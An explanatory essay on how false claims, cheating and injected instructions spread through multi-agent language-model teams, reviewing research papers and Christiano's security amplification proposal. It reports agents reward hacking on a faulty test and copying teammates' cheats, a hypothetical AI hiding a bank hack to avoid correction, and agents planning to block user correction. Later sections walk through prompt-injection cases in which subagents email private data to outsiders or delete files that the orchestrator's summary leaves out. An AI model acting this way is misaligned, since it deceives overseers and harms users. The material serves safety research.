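Suppose the subagent for Prague reports last year's fare. The orchestrator may repeat the figure, or it may leave the figure out and still rank Prague first because of it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count both cases as *adoption*. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count as adoption.

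Xie and colleagues treat a false claim like an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. In each round, the agent reads messages from its neighbours, and each neighbour that has adopted the claim passes it on with probability β. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ, perhaps because it corrects itself or checks the claim with a tool. The probability for the next round is

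s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βs_j(t))],

where the product Π runs over agent i's neighbours j. The first term is the chance that the agent already had the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the claim and at least one neighbour passed it on.

At the start, all of these probabilities are small, so the square bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. Suppose an orchestrator exchanges messages with four subagents, which don't talk to one another, and that β is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. If the orchestrator has adopted the claim with probability 2% and each subagent with probability 1%, the orchestrator's probability after one round is (1 − 0.1) × 2% + 0.2 × 4 × 1% = 2.6%, and each subagent's is (1 − 0.1) × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.3%. Every probability has grown by 30%, and it will grow by about as much in the next round. If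 δ were 0.5 instead, every probability would shrink by 10% per round and the claim would die out.

In this team the claim spreads whenever 2β is greater than δ. The 2 comes from the wiring. For any other team, let A be a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of this table, written ρ(A), takes the place of the 2, and the condition for early growth is

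βρ(A) > δ.

If all five agents read one another's messages, ρ(A) is 4, so the same claim would spread even if agents dropped it 70% of the time.

### Recovery rates near zero

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one agent in a team of five a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four ways of connecting the agents, which determine the values of ρ(A) in the table.

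| Wiring | ρ(A) | β | δ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and four subagents | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |

With an orchestrator, βρ(A) is 1.34. The recovery rate δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so no value of δ would have kept the codeword from spreading.

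A random codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to drop it. The experiment therefore measures how readily they repeat text, and does not show that they almost never correct one another. Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to runs in which the planted text was a false claim, and δ was again at most 0.02. But the model fitted those runs much less closely, and the claims had been worded to sound authoritative. Another fit to two of the same systems gave recovery rates of 0.08 and 0.10.

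The threshold did not predict what happened in the one-way chain. The chain's ρ(A) is zero, so by the condition the codeword should have faded, but it reached 92% of the agents. The condition concerns whether a claim can keep growing by circulating, and in a chain no agent receives the claim back. But a claim needs only four handoffs to reach every agent in a chain of five, so in a short sequential job its spread depends on β rather than the threshold.

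The model also assumes that each neighbour has an independent chance of passing on a claim. With β at 0.37, an agent that hears the claim from four neighbours adopts it 84% of the time. If instead 37% of false claims convince any agent that hears them and the rest convince none, the average β is the same, but hearing a claim four times is no more persuasive than hearing it once. These two cases match the earlier distinction between random and shared failures, with claims in place of inputs.

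Xie and colleagues' results suggest that some false claims spread much more readily than others. When they put a plain false claim into one message, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs, except with MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where the figure was 47%. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it got through in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks they tested, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

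### A notice in the first agent's instructions

In a separate test on the same six frameworks, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in LangChain 89% did, though several of these teams included a reviewer. Agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions, so this test is closer to a mistake by whoever set up the team than to an agent misreading a web page.

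How far a notice spread also depended on which agent received it first. In two frameworks built around an orchestrator, a notice given to the orchestrator reached every agent. A notice given to a subagent reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. The orchestrator's mistakes go directly to all the subagents, but a subagent's claim doesn't reach the others unless the orchestrator adopts it.

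Xie and colleagues built a defence that traces claims to their sources. A program intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It forwards claims that follow from the record and sends claims that contradict it back to the sender with the evidence against them. Depending on the setting, it looks up the remaining claims in a trusted knowledge base or forwards them marked as uncertain.

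With the defence on, 89% to 94% of final products were free of the planted claim, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The number of tokens used per usable result rose from about 12,700 to between 21,000 and 58,000. When the program could detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of products were free of the planted claim, about the same as with no defence. The strictest setting needs a knowledge base that contains the right answer, which a team doing new research may not have.

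### The same error given to one agent or to all

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how the harm from an error depends on whether one agent or every agent sees it. They took questions that require combining facts from several documents and changed a detail such as a name, date or quantity. Under *common exposure*, every agent that reads the shared material gets the altered version, while under *localised exposure* only one agent does. They ran three Qwen models in six workflows: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely.

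Common exposure lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over the six workflows. Localised exposure lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Common exposure did more damage in every combination of model and workflow.

This compares shared and local errors more cleanly than most of the evidence so far, because the model, the question and the workflow stay the same and only the number of agents that receive the error changes. In the transport example, this would mean comparing one subagent reading an outdated page with all of them reading it. The voting studies inferred shared errors from how often models were wrong together, so they did not separate the effects of hard questions and common training from those of anything else the models shared. Jia and colleagues' fault injections compared systems doing different jobs.

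Voting did not protect against errors that all the agents were exposed to. With the largest model, every workflow, including voting, lost between 21 and 33 points of accuracy. That model was also the most accurate before the researchers added errors, so high accuracy on clean material did not mean that a team could handle material with errors. The loss could vary widely between workflows, however. With Qwen2.5 14B, shared errors cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

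Under localised exposure, the other agents still have the correct text, so a wrong date from an exposed agent conflicts with what they have read. Giving copies different evidence is meant to create this situation. Yu and colleagues' results give this approach some support, but they altered the evidence themselves and did not test whether the errors in separate real sources differ. The agent teams they tested also got most questions wrong in some settings even without an added error, so the effect may differ in size for agents that rarely fail.

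### Mistakes that teams correct

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found recovery rates above the near-zero level at which checking would be almost pointless. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering about a fifth of the lines in its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long out of date.

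Average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams (where agents talk as equals), and 23.7 in linear teams. These figures probably overstate the advantage of hierarchy, because the linear and flat groups each included a system that only wrote code, the task most sensitive to errors, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

Studies by Huang and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues both suggest that an orchestrator protects a team against its subagents' mistakes but exposes it to the orchestrator's own. Huang and colleagues found that hierarchy came out best with the fault in a worker. When they moved the fault to the agent giving the instructions in two other systems, performance dropped further. Xie and colleagues found that an orchestrator's error reaches every agent.

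A team of analyst, coder and tester agents solved 76.2% of programming problems normally, but only 43.3% when the coder was faulty. Huang and colleagues then told the agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. With these checks, the team solved 75.0% of the problems, recovering 96% of the loss.

Obvious mistakes were the easiest to recover from, and some even helped. In one run, an agent's code for the Fibonacci numbers already contained a bug, and the researchers added another beside it. A second agent noticed the added bug and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. Here too, a claim got through more easily when it came with reassurance. The same kind of reviewer approved code it had otherwise rejected when the code included a false comment that the bug had been corrected. All six systems could be misled in this way.

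*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked mistakes that the models made themselves. Two or three models wrote in turn about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, each reading the earlier answers. With three models, a score for unsupported claims, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 after the first model to 0.27 after the third. Between one model and the next, 35% of tracked claims were corrected and only 7% became worse.

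Part of that improvement comes from the order of the models. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. So reading earlier answers seems to account for somewhat more than half of the fall, and the change of model for the rest. Factual accuracy slipped from 78.9% to 76.9%, because later models also removed some correct statements or introduced errors into them.

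What the agents could check largely explains the disagreement over recovery. They could compare code with the task, and statements about photosynthesis with what they had learned in training. They had no similar way to check a codeword or a notice about a company's data source. Using a single β and δ for a whole team hides this difference. A mistake is most likely to survive when it concerns something only one agent has seen, and subagents exist largely so that the orchestrator doesn't have to read what they read.

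### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

Agents can pass on behaviors as well as false claims. One such behavior is *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on it with about 20,000 agents, four fifths of which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions prohibited code that singled out test inputs and required an agent that could not finish honestly to stop and explain why. A cheating agent might write a correct program with an extra line that returned the wrong answer for that test.

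When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a file of their teammates' earlier code, in which a program had marked each submission as accepted or rejected according to the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating in teams came from the instructions. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated, and without it only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. An accepted cheat raised the rate further, from 44% to 96% in one experiment.

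Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated, about five times the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would help.

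A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% copied it despite the same warning.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so contact with a cheater was not enough to make cheating spread on every task.

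Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat, but this may not hold across a developer's models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did on its first attempt. The cheats in that study tampered with the testing software and came from small models that had learned to cheat in training.

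Hu and colleagues also studied what happens when one agent combines several agents' submissions into a final program. Cheats mostly survived when no honest submission had passed the tests, but the final program almost never contained a cheat when at least one had. Aggregation was therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where cheats passed but no honest submission did.

### Reliable alone, unreliable in company

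The per-input failure probability θ(x) can describe these results if x includes everything the agent reads. For GPT-5.6 Luna alone with a faulty test, θ(x) is about 0.07. When its file also contains an accepted cheat, x is a different input and θ(x) is about 0.94. Because 0.94 is far above one half, a vote among three copies that had all read the file would approve the cheat 99% of the time.

Rates measured on single agents can be badly wrong for a team, even if every measurement is accurate. If three copies each cheat 7% of the time independently, two or more of them cheat 1.4% of the time, so a majority vote appears to reduce cheating fivefold. But the copies might instead work in turn, each seeing the earlier submissions and whether the tests accepted them. In a rough calculation, the first copy cheats 7% of the time, and each later copy cheats 94% of the time if it has seen a cheat and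 4% if it hasn't. At least two of the three then cheat 10.5% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

MAKER avoids this by keeping the copies apart until they have voted. Christiano's agents talk first, but his formula counts only the copies that are bad at the start, not good copies that turn bad during the discussion.

It may still be possible to predict a team's behaviour from its members if the measurements are made inside the team. Yu and colleagues measured how much each agent's output changed when an error reached it, and chained these measurements along the workflow. Their predictions ranked the effects of different errors and placements well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the agents in between. The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.23, compared with 0.25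 for the simpler method.

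## Christiano's proposal for making attacks harder to find

A vote among copies can't stop an attack that works on every copy. In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of himself to sabotage the group he is working in. If ten copies saw the argument, it would persuade all ten.

Christiano calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with the person it is talking to, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An attack is any series of messages that makes the agent stop cooperating. Prompt injections, threats and misleading philosophical arguments can all be attacks.

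### Difficulty instead of frequency

Because attackers choose their inputs, Christiano preferred to measure an agent's security by how hard a bad input is to find rather than by how often one turns up at random. Even if only one web page in a trillion contains a sentence that makes a subagent misreport fares, the subagent isn't safe when anyone can write such a sentence in an afternoon.

The attacker can be a search process as well as a person. Christiano hoped to train models by searching for the outputs an overseer rates most highly, and a powerful search will tend to find outputs that exploit the overseer's weaknesses.

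Like capability amplification, security amplification proceeds in rounds, and each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If each round doubles the time an attacker needs, twenty rounds turn one day's work into nearly 3,000 years, but if each round only adds a day, they turn it into three weeks. Christiano expected this to work only if the first agent was already secure enough that random inputs rarely made it fail, and he thought humans met that standard. The rounds would remove weaknesses that came from the human, but neither they nor voting would remove those that training introduces.

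### A sentence that no agent reads

In meta-execution, no single agent sees the whole input. The agents work with messages that contain text and *pointers*, which stand for other messages or agents. An agent reads the text but sees only a label for each pointer. It can open a pointer, start a new agent, ask an agent a question, or give its own answer and stop. Each message it views or sends uses part of a fixed budget, which it shares with the agents it consults.

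For the sentence "Ann is not playing solitaire", the first agent receives only the message "the sentence with list of words [red]". The label [red] points to five copies of the agent, each of which has seen one word and can answer questions about it. The agents build up a description of the sentence's meaning by asking questions such as whether a word negates what comes after it.

| Pointer | What an agent reads on opening it |
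|---|---|
| [green] | The assertion that [blue] satisfies [yellow] |
| [blue] | The person whose name is the word [black] |
| [yellow] | Does not satisfy the property [purple] |
| [purple] | Is currently performing the action [white] |
| [white] | Playing the game whose name is the word [grey] |

An agent that opens [yellow] learns that the sentence is a negation, but not what it negates. The copy that handles [grey] has seen only the word "solitaire". Together the agents can work out whether Ann is busy with a card game, although none of them has read the whole sentence. They can also write a reply in pieces, one character at a time if necessary.

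If the input is the web page with the hidden line about Lisbon, an agent might learn only that [page] contains an instruction addressed to [reader]. It could decide that a page about fares has no authority to give instructions, and ignore the line without knowing what the instruction was. Some working systems now hide untrusted text in simpler ways.

### From simple questions to secure groups

Christiano's argument that this makes a group more secure concerns *queries*, by which he means anything one can ask an agent in text. It has five premises:

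1. Some procedure, such as meta-execution, lets a group answer a query by breaking it into smaller ones.
2. Every query has a complexity k, and the simplest query that works as an attack on one agent has complexity kᴬ.
3. A group can break any query more complex than some level k⁰ into strictly simpler queries.
4. The level k⁰ is below kᴬ, so the queries that remain at the end are too simple to be attacks.
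5. A group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible.

If all five hold, a query barely complex enough to corrupt one agent can't corrupt the group, because the agents only see simpler pieces of it. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a member. The next round builds a group out of such groups, and so on.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to pick a query at random. The person might type random characters or ask about something in their own life. Half of the time, they think of a query, imagine answering it, and pick one of the subqueries that come up along the way. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person ends up with query Q, its complexity is

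k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is in bits, and a query with a complexity of k bits turns up about once in 2^k draws. One that turns up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits.

On this scale, adding bits multiplies the difficulty, as security amplification requires. If every split removes at least *c* bits, an attack on a group that splits queries once must have at least kᴬ + *c* bits, so finding it at random takes at least 2^*c* times as many draws. Without such a minimum, the pieces could be strictly simpler, but the gains could still shrink each round until they hardly mattered.

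Whether splitting does make queries simpler depends on how much each piece reveals about the original. Suppose that each query gives rise to *N* subqueries. The person in the thought experiment draws a subquery half of the time and picks one of the *N*, so for any subquery Q′

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Q_i) / 2*N*,

where the sum runs over all the queries Q_i that could have led to it. Q′ is simpler than its original, Q, if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this when Q accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum. With 16 subqueries, 2*N* is 32, or 2^5, so each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. In other words, somebody who sees only the subquery must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which query it came from.

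Christiano's example is the subquery "When did [a] happen?" Many questions could lead to it, such as whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If 1,024 questions lead to it, each with a complexity of 40 bits, their probabilities add up to 2^−30. Dividing by 32 gives 2^−35, so the subquery has a complexity of at most 35 bits. If only 16 such questions led to it, the upper limit would be 41 bits, which would not guarantee that the split had helped.

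Ordinary orchestrators can easily fail this test. If the orchestrator pastes the user's whole request into every message, each subagent can tell exactly what the original was. A narrower message, such as "How much is a monthly pass in Dublin?", could come from many different requests. The test also gets harder to pass as the number of subagents grows. With 100 subagents, each message has to leave out 7.6 bits of information about the request.

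Christiano was sure that this was not yet the right definition. One difficulty is that attackers don't draw queries the way a well-meaning person would. A particular forty-word threat is extremely unlikely under µ, yet a malicious person can write it in a minute, so raising the complexity of the simplest attack is weak protection against people who already know what they want to write. The scheme could help against them mainly by letting agents see only queries simple enough for someone to check in advance.

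### A hundred million questions

Christiano asked how many random queries it would take to find one that corrupts a careful AI researcher who knows about every danger anyone has thought of. A tester who writes a query every thirty seconds would write about 200,000 in a working year, and ten testers would write 2 million. Christiano guessed that with a little deliberate effort, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would with random queries. He concluded that testing the equivalent of 100 million random queries would be easy.

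Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between attacks would begin. These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸ phrases, while reaching 10³⁰ takes between seven and eight words.

The estimates are one person's intuitions about careful people. With language models, a direct test is now affordable. At the projected cost of MAKER's run, about a tenth of a cent per reply, a hundred million queries would cost around $110,000. Testing 10³⁰ queries is infeasible, so an agent that needs to read phrases of eight arbitrary words can't have this kind of guarantee.

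People who discussed the proposal called it *low-bandwidth oversight*, because each agent may receive only inputs from a limited set. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person or agent reads as much as time allows. This is closer to how today's agent teams work, and it is easier to see how it could do useful work, but one corrupted copy can pass the attack on to others.

Christiano points out that one could record a person's response to every query simple enough to be allowed, and replace the person with the resulting table. The group would then reason entirely by looking up answers in the table an enormous number of times. Any doubt that this could produce good judgement also applies to low-bandwidth oversight.

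### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano considered how meta-execution would handle three imaginary weaknesses, without claiming to show that it would fix any of them. In the first, an agent fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. The copies that handle Ann's sentence one word at a time never read the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the agents to produce it themselves while discussing the sentence, and the agents can make this harder by varying their wording at random. If they choose each of the three words from ten equally natural options, the exact phrase comes up one time in a thousand. Voting might overcome a failure that rare, but not one triggered by a phrase like "one more", which will come up whatever the agents do. Christiano would regard an agent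 with that weakness as too insecure to start from.

This case is easy to test with people in place of agents. An experimenter could choose a simple idea and check whether the group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an adversary supplies the input. Christiano had tried meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about claims like these, but he was still unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming.

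The second weakness is an argument that persuades people when it shouldn't. Rewording the argument doesn't help, because its meaning is what persuades people. The group has to split up the evaluation too, with agents answering questions such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" An agent can then judge from a record of these steps whether they justify the conclusion. Christiano's standard is that a sound evaluation should convince somebody who fully understands how it was done. If the record would not convince them, the original argument was unreasonably persuasive.

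When the record of a bad argument looks convincing, one of the steps may contain a faulty inference, and the group can split that step further. Alternatively, the record as a whole may mislead the agents. A record of how they judged it might then mislead them too, and so on at every level. Christiano describes such an argument as a kind of *fixed point*. If one exists, no number of rounds can make attacking the system harder than finding that argument. He struggled to construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived review at every level should be called unreasonable.

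A false belief that all copies share might be an example. If every copy believes that official-looking pages list current prices, an argument that depends on this belief will look sound at every level of review, and last year's fare for Prague will go into the report. An attacker who discovers the belief can exploit it as often as they like.

There is some evidence that people can judge arguments in pieces. Ought (2020), a research organisation, gave participants single steps from short arguments for claims about film reviews, without showing them the review or the other steps. When the claims had no supporting steps, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better with arguments one or two levels deep, because they sometimes spotted an implausible step in the argument for a false claim. Ought described its analysis as exploratory and acknowledged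 limitations in its methods. The experiment supports the premise that groups can split up this kind of task, but it didn't test whether splitting makes the judges harder to corrupt.

Christiano's third case is an intuition that nobody can break down into simpler steps. A person may be able to answer a question in twenty seconds but not explain the answer, and a few such answers may be badly wrong. His example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes people panic and respond irrationally. The group can ask the question in many randomly altered forms, look for reasons to distrust intuition on this subject, and treat the answer as only one piece of evidence.

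Asking a question in different forms works if the bad response depends on the details, but not if the intuition itself is wrong. Christiano again questions whether a wrong intuition should be called a vulnerability. His doubt is fair in ethics, where the right answer may be unclear, but less persuasive for questions of fact, since the Prague fare doesn't depend on anyone's intuition.

### What is lost when no one sees the whole

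Christiano later added a note to his original proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear to him that meta-execution could not work on its own. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his whole approach to AI safety was doomed. In the discussion there, he said he had already had to lower his goals for security amplification because of a reader's comment, but he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

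Half of the prize money went to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the approach, for an objection about skills that people can't break into parts. Dai's example is translation. Someone who speaks French may be able to use that knowledge only by reading whole phrases. *Coup de main* means a helping hand, but agents that each see one word will translate the words as "blow", "of" and "hand".

Christiano proposed splitting the task anyway and accepting a worse translation. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. In effect, the scheme replaces the human overseer with a more limited one who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hoped that groups of such overseers could still learn to use outside help well, including human translators.

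For that to work, the impoverished overseer has to be *universal*, meaning that enough copies together could become arbitrarily smart. Christiano was unsure whether it is, and he returned to the question in *Towards formalizing universality*, which asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. He had been somewhat encouraged by a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image contains. They support their positions with simpler and simpler claims, such as that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, until the judge can settle the matter by looking at a single pixel. After three rounds, he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a group could therefore classify images in small pieces. Idioms may be harder, because no fact about a single word settles what the phrase means.

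In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extended the objection to corrigibility. Noticing that a request is ambiguous, or working out what would help a particular user, may depend on the same kind of inaccessible knowledge as translation. If so, an overseer who sees only small pieces would take requests too literally without realising it. Asking outside experts leads back to the original dilemma, because an attack can corrupt experts who see large pieces, while those who see small pieces can't use everything they know.

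Christiano replied that misunderstanding users is different from working against them. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank account, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence, which he expected a capable agent to avoid. He would consider it a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hacking because it expected the user to correct it. He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped for a core that never resists correction and becomes better at understanding people as more copies work together.

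This makes the goal more achievable, but it also means that security amplification would provide less protection than its name suggests. An attacker who wants Lisbon at the top of the ranking only needs to mislead the agents, not turn them against the user, and agents that know less about the context may be easier to mislead. Another participant in the discussion described a trade-off in how much agents see. They can be competent but corruptible if they see a lot, or safe but incompetent if they see very little, and it is uncertain whether any amount in between would make them both safe and competent enough.

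### Well-behaved members of a badly behaved group

The fifth premise, that corrigible agents form a corrigible group, worried Christiano as well. He wrote in reply to Dai that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." A reader later asked why people had stopped discussing security amplification and meta-execution, having found only one passing reference to either in three years. Another reader answered that the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

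In one of the two ways Christiano described this happening, ideas and habits spread through the group, and those best at spreading survive whether or not they serve the user. Cheating spread among Vaid's agents in much the same way once a program had accepted it. Christiano thought that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this problem, but he found the subject confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

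In the second, steps that each seem sensible combine to produce something dangerous. One agent asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description is bound to contain errors, and the best plan according to a faulty description may include preventing the user from correcting it, since any correction would lead to a worse result as measured by that description.

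When Dai asked what the agents should do instead, Christiano suggested changing the second question to ask what to do given that the description is the best guess about the user's values. An agent that treats the description as a guess has reasons to check with the user and to keep its actions reversible. If its plan starts to include a step for stopping the user from interfering, it should recognise that something has gone wrong. Agents would have to take the same care with small tasks. When they ask for the fastest way to make toast, they should ask about the drawbacks of each method at the same time.

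Christiano acknowledged that whoever splits up the tasks needs more than good sense. They have to understand which kinds of question are dangerous, and he did not yet have a full account of that himself. This objection is serious for meta-execution because splitting up tasks is a sort of programming, and a mistake in it can affect the whole group even if every agent answers its own question well.

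An attacker could also supply the program that the agents carry out. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of the prize for pointing out that a group capable of handling general questions can probably carry out any computation that its input describes. Hackers already do something related when they take over a program by running fragments of its own legitimate code in a new order. In the transport example, a web page might describe a seemingly reasonable method for comparing cities, consisting of twenty simple calculations that always put Lisbon first. Each agent would do one calculation correctly, and the group would produce the result the attacker wanted without any agent being corrupted.

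Designers might have to accept that such inputs exist and try to make them hard to find. The AI researcher William Saunders added that hiding information from the agents then has a drawback, because it makes these inputs harder to detect. An agent that sees only one calculation can't tell that the method was rigged, though it might have noticed if it had read the whole page.

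## Injected instructions that pass through subagents

Meta-execution would show each agent only a fragment of a hostile page. In the agent teams that companies now run, a subagent usually reads the whole page and reports back in ordinary prose. Its report may repeat the hidden instruction or contain only the instruction's effect, such as the false fare in the Lisbon example. The orchestrator requested the report, so it has little reason to doubt it. If the subagent has a tool that can carry out the instruction, it may also act on it immediately.

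The orchestrator can also pass on an injected instruction without obeying it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with a team of agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. One subagent fetched the records from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction, and the orchestrator included the resulting summary in its request to a second subagent. That subagent messaged the colleague but also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had a defence that kept its own tools' output from changing its plan, but the second subagent received the planted instruction as part of the orchestrator's request.

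Research on self-spreading instructions predates most of today's agent products. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) credits Lee and Tiwari with first showing, in 2024, that a prompt can copy itself from agent to agent. The same year, Gu and colleagues described a single image that could compromise a million image-reading agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented an "AI worm" in 2025. Also in 2025, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov demonstrated an attack they called laundering, in which a file-reading agent relayed a forged error message to an orchestrator, which treated the message as more trustworthy because it came from another agent.

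### More ways in, and more agents to get past

Splitting work among agents can help or hinder an attacker. Let *q* now be the probability that a subagent obeys instructions in a hostile page it reads, rather than its earlier meaning in the approval vote. If *n* subagents each read such a page independently and one obedient subagent is enough to do harm, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The same formula applies to a task that fails if any part is bad. If *q* is 2%, the attack's chance of success is 9.6% with five subagents and 64% with fifty.

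The formula counts readings rather than agents, so one agent that read all fifty pages would also have about fifty chances to obey an injected instruction. A team creates extra chances if it reads more material than a single agent would, or if several of its members read the same page. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case of the second situation. An orchestrator running on the model Minimax-M3 sent a subagent to summarise a page about Python programming. The page contained an injected instruction to delete a file, and the subagent deleted it. A second subagent, sent to verify the first one's work, confirmed the page's title, headings and nine topics, and also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator's final answer summarised the page but did not mention the missing file.

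Redundant copies therefore protect an answer better than they prevent a harmful action. Suppose three copies read a hostile page and each independently has a 10% chance of obeying it. If the attacker wants a false fare in the report, a majority vote cuts the chance of success from 10% to 2.8%. If the attacker wants a file deleted, only one copy has to obey, so the chance rises to 27%. If the injected wording works on either every copy or none, both chances stay at 10% however many copies are added.

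The opposite calculation applies when only the last agent can do harm and the instruction has to reach it through other agents' summaries. If the first agent passes the instruction on with probability *q*₁, the second with probability *q*₂, and the last obeys with probability *q*₃, the attack succeeds with probability

*q*₁*q*₂*q*₃.

Multiplying 50%, 30% and 20% gives 3%. *When Child Inherits* (2026) assumes the first injection has occurred and studies what happens next in the software that connects the agents.

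The first formula applies to a flat group of subagents with their own tools, and the second applies to a chain of agents that can only summarise. When subagents can only report to an orchestrator, an attack can enter through any of them, but it must get past both a subagent and the orchestrator. The risk is 1 − (1 − *q*₁*q*₂)^*n*, where *q*₂ is the chance that the orchestrator acts on a tainted report. If *q*₁ is 10%, *q*₂ is 30% and there are five hostile pages, the attack succeeds 14% of the time. A single agent with the same 10% weakness would follow the injected instructions on at least one of the five pages 41% of the time. If the orchestrator acts on whatever its subagents report, *q*₂ is close to 1 and the orchestrator adds almost no protection.

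### Success rates in whole teams

Paul and Nandy built a team of six agents for analysing financial documents and tried 14 kinds of attack on it, with 50 different texts for each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

| Where the attack came in | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the user | 19% |
| Documents and other tool outputs | 43% |
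| Messages between agents | 31% |
| The orchestrator's routing and combining of work | 28% |

Paul and Nandy ran the team of agents on three 2024 models in turn (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and report the highest of the three rates for each kind of attack. The rates in the table may therefore come from different models, and they probably overstate the risk with any one of them. Paul and Nandy also didn't test a single agent on the same tasks. They compare their 19% with a benchmark on which 24% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4 alone, but those attacks were in tool outputs, where the team's rate was 43%. The models and tasks also differed, so neither comparison can show what effect the extra agents had.

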